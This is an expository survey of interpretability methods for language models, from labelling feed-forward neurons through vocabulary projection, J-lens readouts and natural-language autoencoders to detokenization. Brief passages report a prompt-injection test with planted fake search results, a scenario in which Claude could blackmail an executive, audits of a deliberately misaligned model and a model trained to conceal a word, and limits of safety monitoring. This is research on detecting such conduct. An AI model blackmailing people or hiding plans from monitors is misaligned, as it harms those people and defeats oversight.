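In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) labelled both the input and output sides of neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 neurons and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the examples. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". Topics such as television shows became more common in higher layers.

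The neurons' output vectors were harder to connect to these patterns. For each neuron, the researchers compared the top token of its output vector with the token that came next in its most strongly activating example. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Matching one token in one example is a strict test, but even among the 100 neurons whose output vectors most strongly favoured a single token, only 46 had a match in any of their top 50 examples. In one of the best matches, the top token was "part", which was also the next word in 92% of the neuron's examples, as in "in large part".

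In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) examined whether the top tokens have anything in common. Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens of each output vector and marked any group of at least four that shared a concept. In GPT-2, one vector's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". Another had "kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds" and "hours". The researchers also included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

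| Share of top tokens matched to a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole feed-forward layers | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The random vectors serve as a control for how much order people find in noise. In the Wikipedia model, all the matches for random vectors were names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary. The real vectors did clearly better in both models, but nearly two thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 belonged to no recognised group. Geva and colleagues consider their figures an underestimate, since the students had to judge rare words and word fragments without context and needed 8.5 minutes per vector. The Wikipedia model has a vocabulary of whole words, which may be one reason its lists were easier to read.

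The figures for whole layers, which leave out groups of very common words and punctuation, are low because a layer's output combines many neurons. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. A correct label for one neuron is therefore little help in predicting what the whole layer will promote.

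The 2022 paper also includes a causal test, in which increasing the weight of ten output vectors reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. This suggests that at least some output labels are good enough to guide changes to a model's behaviour.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper, still uses the key-value view. If the conclusion in its title is right, researchers may lose little by labelling a model's own neurons instead of training a separate dictionary of features.

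### Whole matrices as tables of tokens

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to all of a transformer's weights, including attention. They worked mostly with GPT-2, which uses the same table for input and output, so each token t has a single vector e_t. An attention head multiplies what it reads by a matrix, W_VO, and writes the result to the residual stream. For any two tokens s and t, one can therefore compute:

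score(s → t) = e_s W_VO e_tᵀ

A high score means that attending to s makes the head promote t. The same calculation with the matrix that controls attention shows which tokens attend to which. The resulting tables are very large, with a row and a column for every token, and researchers read only the highest-scoring pairs.

In GPT-2 medium, some heads' top token pairs concerned gender, geography, spelling or parts of speech, but Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand from 384. Their example neurons had keys and values that shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens, a condition that only about 5% of all neurons met. The examples show that readable weights exist, but could easily mislead a reader into thinking they are typical.

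Also, a head in a late layer receives a residual stream that all the earlier layers have changed. A table of token pairs instead describes its response to raw token vectors, which it never receives in practice.

The method can also be applied to changes in weights. After Dar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the changes often mapped to words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This worked for the feed-forward keys and three of the attention matrices, but not for the feed-forward values or the attention output matrix. That is surprising because those two sets of weights write directly to the residual stream, and the justification for reading weights through the output vocabulary is clearest for them.

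### Explanations written by a language model

Hand labelling can't keep up with models that have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the input-based label. Their method, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise in the course notes *Automated Interpretability*, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages with the neuron's activation marked at each token and writes a short explanation of what activates it.
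2. A language model that has only the explanation predicts the neuron's activation at each token of a text.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Explanations scored higher when a more capable model wrote them, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people.

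Scoring labels by correlation tends to favour ones that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case in which the feature is active, but also many in which it isn't. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "won't".

A more serious problem is that a high score doesn't show that the neuron affects anything. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-4 explanations in two ways. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted its explanation and no other text, and they intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the concept through the model's computation. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the neurons did not causally influence the concepts in their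 explanations.

Researchers have since applied automated explanation to sparse autoencoder features, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Most such pipelines still explain a feature using only the text that activates it.

### Do output-based labels do better?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on about 12,000 neurons and features from four models. They used three methods to collect evidence, and GPT-4o mini turned the evidence into a description each time:

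- Activating text uses the five passages that activate the feature most.
- Vocabulary projection uses the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens after multiplying the feature's vector by W_U.
- Token change holds the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random snippets of text, and uses the tokens whose logits change most on average.

Vocabulary projection looks only at the weights, while token change lets all the later layers respond.

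In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more strongly on average. In the output test, the researchers strengthened or weakened the feature while the model being studied continued openings such as "I think", then repeated this with two random features. GPT-4o mini had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

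The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed, with margins of error of up to 2.9 points.

| Sparse autoencoder features | Test | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Token change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward | input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| | output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| | output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
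| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| | output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

Labels based on activating text are much better at predicting what activates a feature. Output-based labels have a less consistent advantage on the output test. For residual-stream features, the advantage was clear in Gemma-2 2B, where vocabulary projection scored 56.5 and activating text 49.2, but all three methods scored about the same in GPT-2. Many scores are also not far above 33, so many descriptions of either kind fail to identify how the feature affects the model's text.

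Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests, which is consistent with each kind capturing different facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. The input-based and output-based descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

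Output-based labels take little computation to produce. Describing every feed-forward neuron in Gemma-2 2B from activating text takes about 140 times as much computation as vocabulary projection, even with a small sample of text. Output-based labels also don't require activating text, so they can be produced for "dead" features, which nothing in the dataset activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these labels to write prompts for 1,850 dead features, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts they counted were a single token after the marker that opens a text. They also made about 1,600 attempts per feature, so activating a feature is weak evidence that its label is right.

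Vocabulary projection did worst in early layers and improved with depth, which fits the near-zero agreement that Geva and colleagues found in layers 1 to 10. Yet the students in the 2022 study recognised groups of related tokens in every layer. An early unit can therefore have a coherent list of top tokens even though it affects the output mostly through later layers that respond to it in some other way.

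### What the top of a list leaves out

Even for a unit in the last layer, the top tokens may not be the ones it affects most. Ignoring normalization, a unit with activation m and output vector v multiplies the odds of each token t by exp(m u_t · v), where u_t is the token's row of W_U. The resulting change in the token's probability also depends on how likely the token already was.

Suppose a unit adds 3 to the logit of " sushi" and 1 to the logit of " the", and leaves all other logits unchanged. If " the" starts with a probability of 30% and " sushi" with 0.001%, they rise to about 54% and 0.013%. A list of tokens ranked by how much the unit adds to their logits puts " sushi" first, so a researcher might call this a food unit, but in this context its main effect is to make " the" much more likely. A list of 30 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary also leaves out more than 99.9% of the scores.

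The tokens a neuron promotes also depend on the sign of its activation. A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector, but many newer models use gated neurons, whose activation can be negative. A negative activation promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list.

These problems are worse when nobody runs the model at all. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies a standard decomposition to the unembedding matrix:

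W_U = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the space of final vectors, the matching column of U gives the pattern of logits that direction produces, and S gives its strength. Miyashita read the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions in three models. In gpt-oss-120b, one direction's list contained "Instances", "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors", which are plainly software terms. Another list mixed "auditor" with "evangel", "imperson", "vamp" and "sabot". Miyashita interprets this list as authority and its subversion, which shows how easily a person can find a theme in a mixed list.

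Miyashita also measured how similar the 20 tokens' rows of W_U are to each other, with 1 as the maximum. The highest score was 0.88, for a direction in Gemma-2 2B whose tokens come from old books printed with the long s, which looks like an f. This is a good clue that the training data included such books. A high score doesn't guarantee that the tokens share a concept, since the highest scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B belonged to groups of Korean characters that share a script but not a meaning.

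Another weakness of the decomposition is that it doesn't determine which end of a direction the token list shows, since reversing the sign of the same column in both U and V gives an equally valid result. A direction also matters only if the model's final vectors vary along it, which can't be determined from the weights alone. Miyashita proposes that Gemma's strongest directions make its output easy to control, but doesn't test this by intervening, and labels a further idea about Google's training methods as speculation.

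### "Wait" and "Nope"

Token labels are more convincing when they come with an intervention. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning that models write out before answering. Often the model carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in its reasoning, then gave the right final answer without mentioning any correction.

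To find a direction for this behaviour, the researchers ran 1,000 arithmetic questions with and without an inserted mistake, using cases where both final answers were right. They averaged the activations over the answer tokens and subtracted one mean from the other:

v = mean(with mistake) − mean(without mistake)

They then scored v against the vocabulary. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Wait", "however", "but" and a Chinese phrase for "but actually". For Qwen3-4B, the top tokens included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually", but also "really", "oque" and a closing bracket after a question mark. Qwen's top ten scores ranged only from 1.78 to 1.56, so no token stands out.

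These words fit a direction for noticing errors, but they would fit a direction for contrast in general equally well. Steering gives better evidence. On one benchmark, adding v raised the models' accuracy at finding errors in step-by-step maths solutions by about 5%. On arithmetic questions with inserted mistakes, adding v raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

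The steered Qwen model also became somewhat more likely to find fault with correct solutions. The effects on ordinary benchmarks were small, and less uniform than Phan and colleagues report. Adding v lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 71.3% to 70.3%, and subtracting it raised Qwen3-4B's score on one competition from 46.7% to 50%. "Critique" is a reasonable name for the direction. The tokens suggested what to test, but the evidence for the name comes mainly from the steering.

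### Training units to be readable

All these methods label units that training produced without any regard for readability. Oskin, whose transformers made of simple logical operations came up earlier, changes the units themselves. Each feed-forward layer computes two sets of values between 0 and 1:

A = σ(W_a x), B = σ(W_b x)

where σ squeezes any number into that range. The layer's units are the products A × B, which is high when both are present, and A × (1 − B), which is high when A is present and B isn't. What a unit writes to the residual stream remains unconstrained.

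A value v is easiest to interpret when it is close to 0 or 1, so Oskin penalises v(1 − v), which is largest at one half. Pushed too hard, this ruined the model. The reason follows from an identity, in which μ is the average of v over many tokens:

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance of v

A useful detector that is 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A value stuck at 1 also has a penalty of zero, but it carries no information and training reaches it more easily. To prevent this, Oskin adds another penalty on any value that varies too little.

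With this change, 78% of the feed-forward values and 50% of the values that attention moves were both decisive and dependent on context, and the model performed about as well as an ordinary one. In the deep layers, edits to its units were 50 to 184 times more local than edits to conventional neurons. The percentages measure whether units switch cleanly on and off, but such a unit can still respond to an incoherent set of tokens, so a person may not be able to describe what switches it on.

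Oskin treats what a unit detects and whether its output has a name as separate questions. He looks for names by reading each unit's output through a tuned lens, because the plain vocabulary projection is unreadable in the middle of the network. Even in a model designed for legibility, only about half of the feed-forward values corresponded to a recognisable category of tokens. Features without names tended to be abstract and spread over many units, while features tied to particular tokens usually had a unit of their own.

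## Which of a model's concepts have no single-token name?

Any vocabulary readout can only output tokens, so it misses features without names, like those in Oskin's models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* rebuilds Claude's activations from token directions to estimate how much of the model's activity can be described in tokens.

### Rebuilding an activation from tokens

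The J-lens has more token directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so someone free to combine them in any amounts could rebuild practically any vector, meaningful or not. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions, in positive amounts:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

Here v₁ to v_k are the directions of k tokens chosen by an algorithm called gradient pursuit. This resembles a sparse autoencoder with a labeled dictionary. The part of h reconstructed from the k directions is its J-space component, and the rest is the remainder.

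To choose k, the researchers added directions until another one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction would. This k was near zero in the first third of the layers and typically about 25 in the middle ones. With that many directions, tokens never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

One idea can occupy many token directions, so 25 directions may represent fewer than 25 concepts. When Claude had read only "shark", the first word of a list, the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When the words in the list were unrelated, the readout at any point contained only about six of the words Claude had read, even counting all the middle layers together.

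Sparse autoencoder features also suggest that tokens describe a minority of what the model represents. Excluding features that just predict the next token, at most about 15% had J-lens scores that peaked sharply on a few tokens. One feature in this group responds to numerical limits, and its top tokens are forms of "limit" in several languages. Features outside the group include one for the variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. A phrase can describe either of these, but no single token names them, and their top tokens were unrelated to their apparent meanings.

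### What 6% of a vector can do

A part this small could be unimportant, so Gurnee and colleagues tested what it does. They recorded Claude's activation just before it answered a prompt of the form "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They used 16 token directions to split this vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of 6–7% of the variance.

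Next, they asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item it had chosen for another, either along the pure token directions or along one part of the concept vectors.

| Swap along | Share of concept vector's variance | New item among top five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pure token directions | – | 88% |
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% |
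| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The remainder's 5% effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant token directions at their original values, so the effect had apparently passed through them.

All the swaps were scaled to the same size, which enlarged the J-space component considerably, since it is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The result shows that the component's direction affects what Claude says far more than the remainder's does, but not that the component has this much influence at its natural size. The result also follows partly from how the J-lens is defined, which is by effects on output tokens.

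A test on unspoken intermediate steps avoids the second problem. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken concept without using the J-lens. The vector's J-space component accounted for 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that component changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping pure token directions did. Swapping the rest of the vector worked in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the token directions were held fixed.

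Variance measures how widely activations spread along a direction, not how much information they carry. Suppose one number is +10 or −10 and another is +1 or −1, each with equal odds and independently of the other. The second number accounts for about 1% of the total variance but carries one bit, the same as the first.

Later layers can also amplify a small component. In Claude's middle layers, the next feed-forward layer responded up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens direction as to a random one. Its response to the directions that individual neurons write to was about as weak as its response to random directions.

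### Writing Spanish without "Spanish"

The remainder still has a function, as the Spanish-to-French swap described earlier shows. Gurnee and colleagues ran the swap on eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and changed only the tokens of the question about each passage.

| Task for a Spanish passage | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
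| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was much the same across all eight passages. For the last two tasks, Claude must get the language from somewhere other than the token direction at the question, possibly from the passage itself, whose activations the researchers did not change.

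Another experiment separates the word from the property more clearly. The researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The token "python" rose in the J-lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely moved, although it did move for real Python code. The reverse happened with verb tense. A sentence in the past tense shifted the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" ranked low in the J-lens.

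Someone who reads only the token lists will mostly miss this kind of processing, and a better ranking of the same tokens wouldn't help.

### "Prompt" and "injection"

Other concepts do take part in reasoning but have names longer than one token. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", an attack that plants misleading text or instructions in material a model will read. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research and received made-up results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Partway through these results, the tokens "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison" dominated the J-lens readout.

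A reader who knows the term "prompt injection" will connect "prompt" and "injection", but nothing in the list links them. The same problem affects concepts that have single-token names. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

Some arithmetic operations may also lack a single-token name. For "(4+17)*2+7=", Gurnee and colleagues found a "doubled" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70. The final addition was only partly visible in the token directions, and English has no single word for adding seven, unlike doubling. The researchers suggest that Claude may have combined "+7" into a single operation too, one that the J-lens can't show as a single token, but they haven't shown that it did.

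They suspect that some of their swaps failed because the concepts had no single-token name. At some positions the top tokens make no sense to them, and they can't tell whether the cause is noise, a concept without such a name, or a meaning they failed to recognise. Safety monitoring could therefore miss a plan because its central idea takes more than one token to express.

### A direction for a whole word

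The J-lens can't be extended to "blackmail" just by adding a row to a table. The model has to output "black" before it can complete the word, so the probability of the whole word depends on a token it hasn't yet produced. Gurnee and colleagues get around this with a "template lens":

1. Start with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that end just before w would naturally appear and never use it.
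2. Run the model on these passages and average the activations at the last position, which gives a vector μ_w.
3. Subtract the average μ over all the words, and reduce the weight of directions along which activations vary a lot anyway:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and λ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. Suppose there are two uncorrelated coordinates, and the average for "blackmail" is 2 above the overall average in both. If the variances are 100 and 1, and λ is negligible, the template is (0.02, 2). The second coordinate gets more weight because a difference of 2 is unremarkable in the first but a good clue in the second.

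Researchers can use templates to read and swap concepts, as they do with J-lens directions. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext" at a position where the template lens showed "blackmail". When Claude had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed its answer from "Russian" to "German".

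On 126 questions whose unspoken concept was one to four tokens long, the J-lens did much worse on longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens didn't close the gap.

The template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does and probably for the same reason. A few irrelevant words kept appearing near the top, so the researchers removed them from the list. Each word requires a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to add it to the list beforehand, which is difficult for phrases because there are so many.

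*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) generates candidates from the text and a first-token clue, then derives a direction from each candidate's wording alone. To check that the candidates' ranking depends on the activation, the method swaps in a different activation and keeps the candidates fixed.

### Phrases nobody listed in advance

Gurnee and colleagues' "oracle lens" also removes the need for a list, but it requires training two more models. The first learns to turn a phrase into a template direction and then stays fixed. The second proposes phrases, and training rewards it when a positive combination of their directions reconstructs the activation well.

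In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance. This figure uses the same rescaling as the one for templates, so it isn't comparable with the 10% for single tokens. In the blackmail test, the phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him", which show who has power over whom. At most positions, however, the phrases only predict the upcoming text. Phrases that comment on the situation appear mainly at punctuation, line breaks and the ends of messages.

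Another approach is to have a language model describe the vector. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a general method that takes a vector from one prompt and inserts it at a chosen position and layer of another prompt, in the same model or a different one. If the second prompt asks for a description, the model's continuation is the readout. Other choices of prompt and layer reproduce older methods, including the logit lens.

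Training the describing model for the task helps considerably. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tunes language models on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's activations. Training took 10 hours of H100 GPU time for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours of H200 time for Llama-3.3-70B. The trained model can also examine fine-tuned versions of the original model without further training.

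A researcher can ask an oracle a specific question, but the answer may be a guess based on the question itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles of this kind in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that rewording a question shifted scores by as much as 10%. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

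Correct answers can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, in which case the answer doesn't show how the model interpreted it. The paper proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions, but says these changes will probably solve these problems only partly.

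### Descriptions without a question

Natural-language autoencoders, the main subject of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, don't use questions. A verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training reduces the average of:

‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first train the verbalizer and the reconstructor on Claude's summaries of the text, because without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense. The descriptions typically explain 30–40% of the variance after this step and 60–80% after the main training. This is far above the 10% for token directions, but the reconstructor is a large network that can fill in much that a description only implies, while a list of tokens is scored without that help.

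The method helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before "vodka", the first word in the message with any Russian association. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

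The J-lens showed no Russian tokens at those early positions. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods by giving each to an automated investigator, which judged 18 claims about six transcripts. On the language case, the investigator averaged 9.9 points out of 10 with the autoencoder and 6.0 with the J-lens. On a case where Claude chose an even number for a reward after being asked for an odd one, it averaged 10.0 with the autoencoder and 4.5 with the J-lens. Scores on the other four cases were close. The correct answers came from the autoencoder study, which favours the autoencoder, and the J-lens needs far fewer resources, so its overall results are good.

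The autoencoder also helped auditing agents find out why a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved as it did, without seeing its training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

### Fluent but invented

A paragraph of good English is easier to believe than a ranked list of tokens, which readers know they have to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their English descriptions often contained false claims about the text, and that training didn't reduce the rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned.

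Claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this test can't show whether a particular claim is true. All these checks concern the text, which anyone can read, and there is no equivalent record of what the model represented internally.

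Editing a description gives some causal evidence that some of the information in it matters to the model, though not necessarily every sentence. When Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. This steered the rhyme successfully about half the time.

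*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. It cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified those activations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. A few accurate details about a passage may distinguish its activation from 999 others, even if they leave out everything the model inferred.

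Some evidence suggests that the descriptions contain more than a summary of the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays whose writers had one of nine native languages. Qwen3-8B had to name the writer's native language, either from the essay or from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations while reading it. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The activations thus held information that the model failed to report from the text, but this result doesn't show whether the model used that information.

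Secrets that researchers have trained into a model make a cleaner test, because the researchers know the right answer and it isn't in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. For most models trained to conceal a particular word, the descriptions revealed it. The method also beat a baseline without access to the model's internals at detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly, but it did not beat the best existing methods.

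### Features of a whole turn

All these readouts start from activations at individual token positions, but a property such as tone or genre may belong to a whole passage. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work by Der, Kamath and Thompson on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which replace the single token with a turn of conversation as the unit. For a turn of n tokens, the average is:

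h_turn = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

This averaging preserves a signal that is present throughout the turn, but it divides a signal that appears at only one position by n. It also discards the order of the positions. It should therefore work better for a feature that represents formal writing than for one that represents the step where a calculation went wrong.

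## What happens to meaning when a word is split into fragments?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two runs in which Claude copied a sentence containing the word "crookedly" while doing another task. When Claude was thinking of citrus fruits, the J-lens readout at "ook" went from "orange" to "edly", neither of which has anything to do with crookedness. When it had to work out 3² − 2, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly".

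The middle layers showed the side task and the last layers showed the spelling. Every entry in the list at "ook" is readable, but a reader learns nothing from it about how Claude interpreted "crookedly". If the model represents the meaning of a split word at all, a reader has to know where to look for it.

### Before the last fragment arrives

The vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. In "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn", the tokens after " fl" don't affect the vector at " fl" in any layer, so it can't represent a flugelhorn unless the earlier words make the word predictable. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) make the same point about the Space Needle in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. A model can't add facts about Seattle at "Space", because the text might continue with "Jam" or "Station".

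They note that this isn't a strict rule. After "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower. Copying is another exception. The word "crookedly" was in Claude's instructions, so Claude had probably identified the word it was writing by "ook".

This complicates any display with one row per token, such as the PatchLens grid. Each row is labeled with a fragment, but its vector may represent a whole word or only a prediction of the next piece. Feucht and colleagues point out that "patrolling" is split into "pat" and "rolling", so a reader who trusts the label "rolling" could misread that row. They also note that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The splits also depend on capitalization, with two tokens for "Hawaii" and four for "hawaii".

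### Putting the word back together

Detokenization is the process by which a model's early layers combine fragments into a representation of the whole word or phrase. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each fragment starts as its own row of W_E, whatever word it belongs to.
2. In the first few layers, attention heads at the last fragment read the earlier fragments and add information about them to the residual stream.
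3. Feed-forward layers respond to the combination and add a representation of the word.
4. Later layers can then read the word from the position of its last fragment.

When the model writes a split word, its last layers turn the word back into pieces. Feucht and colleagues report that in 2022 Anthropic researchers found neurons that help join pieces into words and others that help split them again. Some early neurons were active on the last token of multi-token words, famous names and compound nouns. A late neuron might be active on "st" and promote "rag", which helps to spell "straggler".

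A single neuron rarely represents a single word. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, limiting each probe to a few neurons. Many neurons in early layers each responded to many unrelated phrases, but the model could still represent "social security" through a combination of them. A researcher who labels neurons by the text that activates them most strongly may therefore find that an early neuron's top passages have nothing in common.

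### Is the word really there?

The most detailed evidence for whole words comes from Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*. They first tested whether the 32-layer Llama2-7B distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier given only the vector at the last token distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. Given the vector at the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%. The signal therefore appears when the word is complete, and familiar neighbouring fragments alone don't explain it.

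Next they tried to identify the word itself in three cases. They cut words that have their own token into pieces, so "cats" became "ca" and "ts". They introduced typos, which also break words up. And they used words that the tokenizer always splits.

| Vector at the last fragment | Best layers | Identified there | Identified in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words cut into pieces | about 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
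| Single-token words with typos | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Words with no token of their own | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The best layers in the table aren't directly comparable, because they were found with different methods. For the first two rows, Kaplan and colleagues looked for the nearest row of the input table W_E instead of using the usual logit lens, which uses W_U and mostly shows the next token. A word without its own token has no row in W_E or W_U, so for these words they put the vector into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" in place of X, and counted a success if the model wrote out all of the word's tokens.

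The prompt did not recover the remaining 22.6% of split words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no internal entry for them, though the prompt may also have missed some entries that exist.

The researchers also examined how the model forms a representation of the whole word. In two-token words, the last token attended strongly to the one before it during the first two or three layers, then attended to it very little. A few layers later, feed-forward outputs began to resemble the whole word. When the researchers removed only those outputs, which came from about 5% of the layers for each word, the identification rate fell from 85% to 18%.

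The test's design accounts for part of that drop, because the removed vectors were the ones that resembled the answer. In a better test, Llama2-7B named a country's capital 88% of the time when the researchers split the country's name in two. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random feed-forward outputs, and to 41% when they removed the ones that resembled the country's name. The model evidently needed the rebuilt word to recall the fact.

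### Forgetting the pieces

If the last fragment of a word comes to represent the whole word, it may lose information about the fragment itself. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to recover the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. At most positions, the probes could still recover the current and preceding tokens after several layers, but at the last token of a multi-token word or name, their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. The researchers call this token erasure.

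"Erasure" is a strong word for this. Kaplan and colleagues got the same model to spell out complete words from vectors in layers 5 to 7, so those vectors must still determine the fragments. They probably encode the fragments in a form that a probe trained on ordinary tokens can't decode.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a way of listing a model's implicit vocabulary, the words and phrases that it handles as units although its tokenizer has no token for them. For a sequence of n tokens:

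score = (self + inside − outside) / (1 + 2n)

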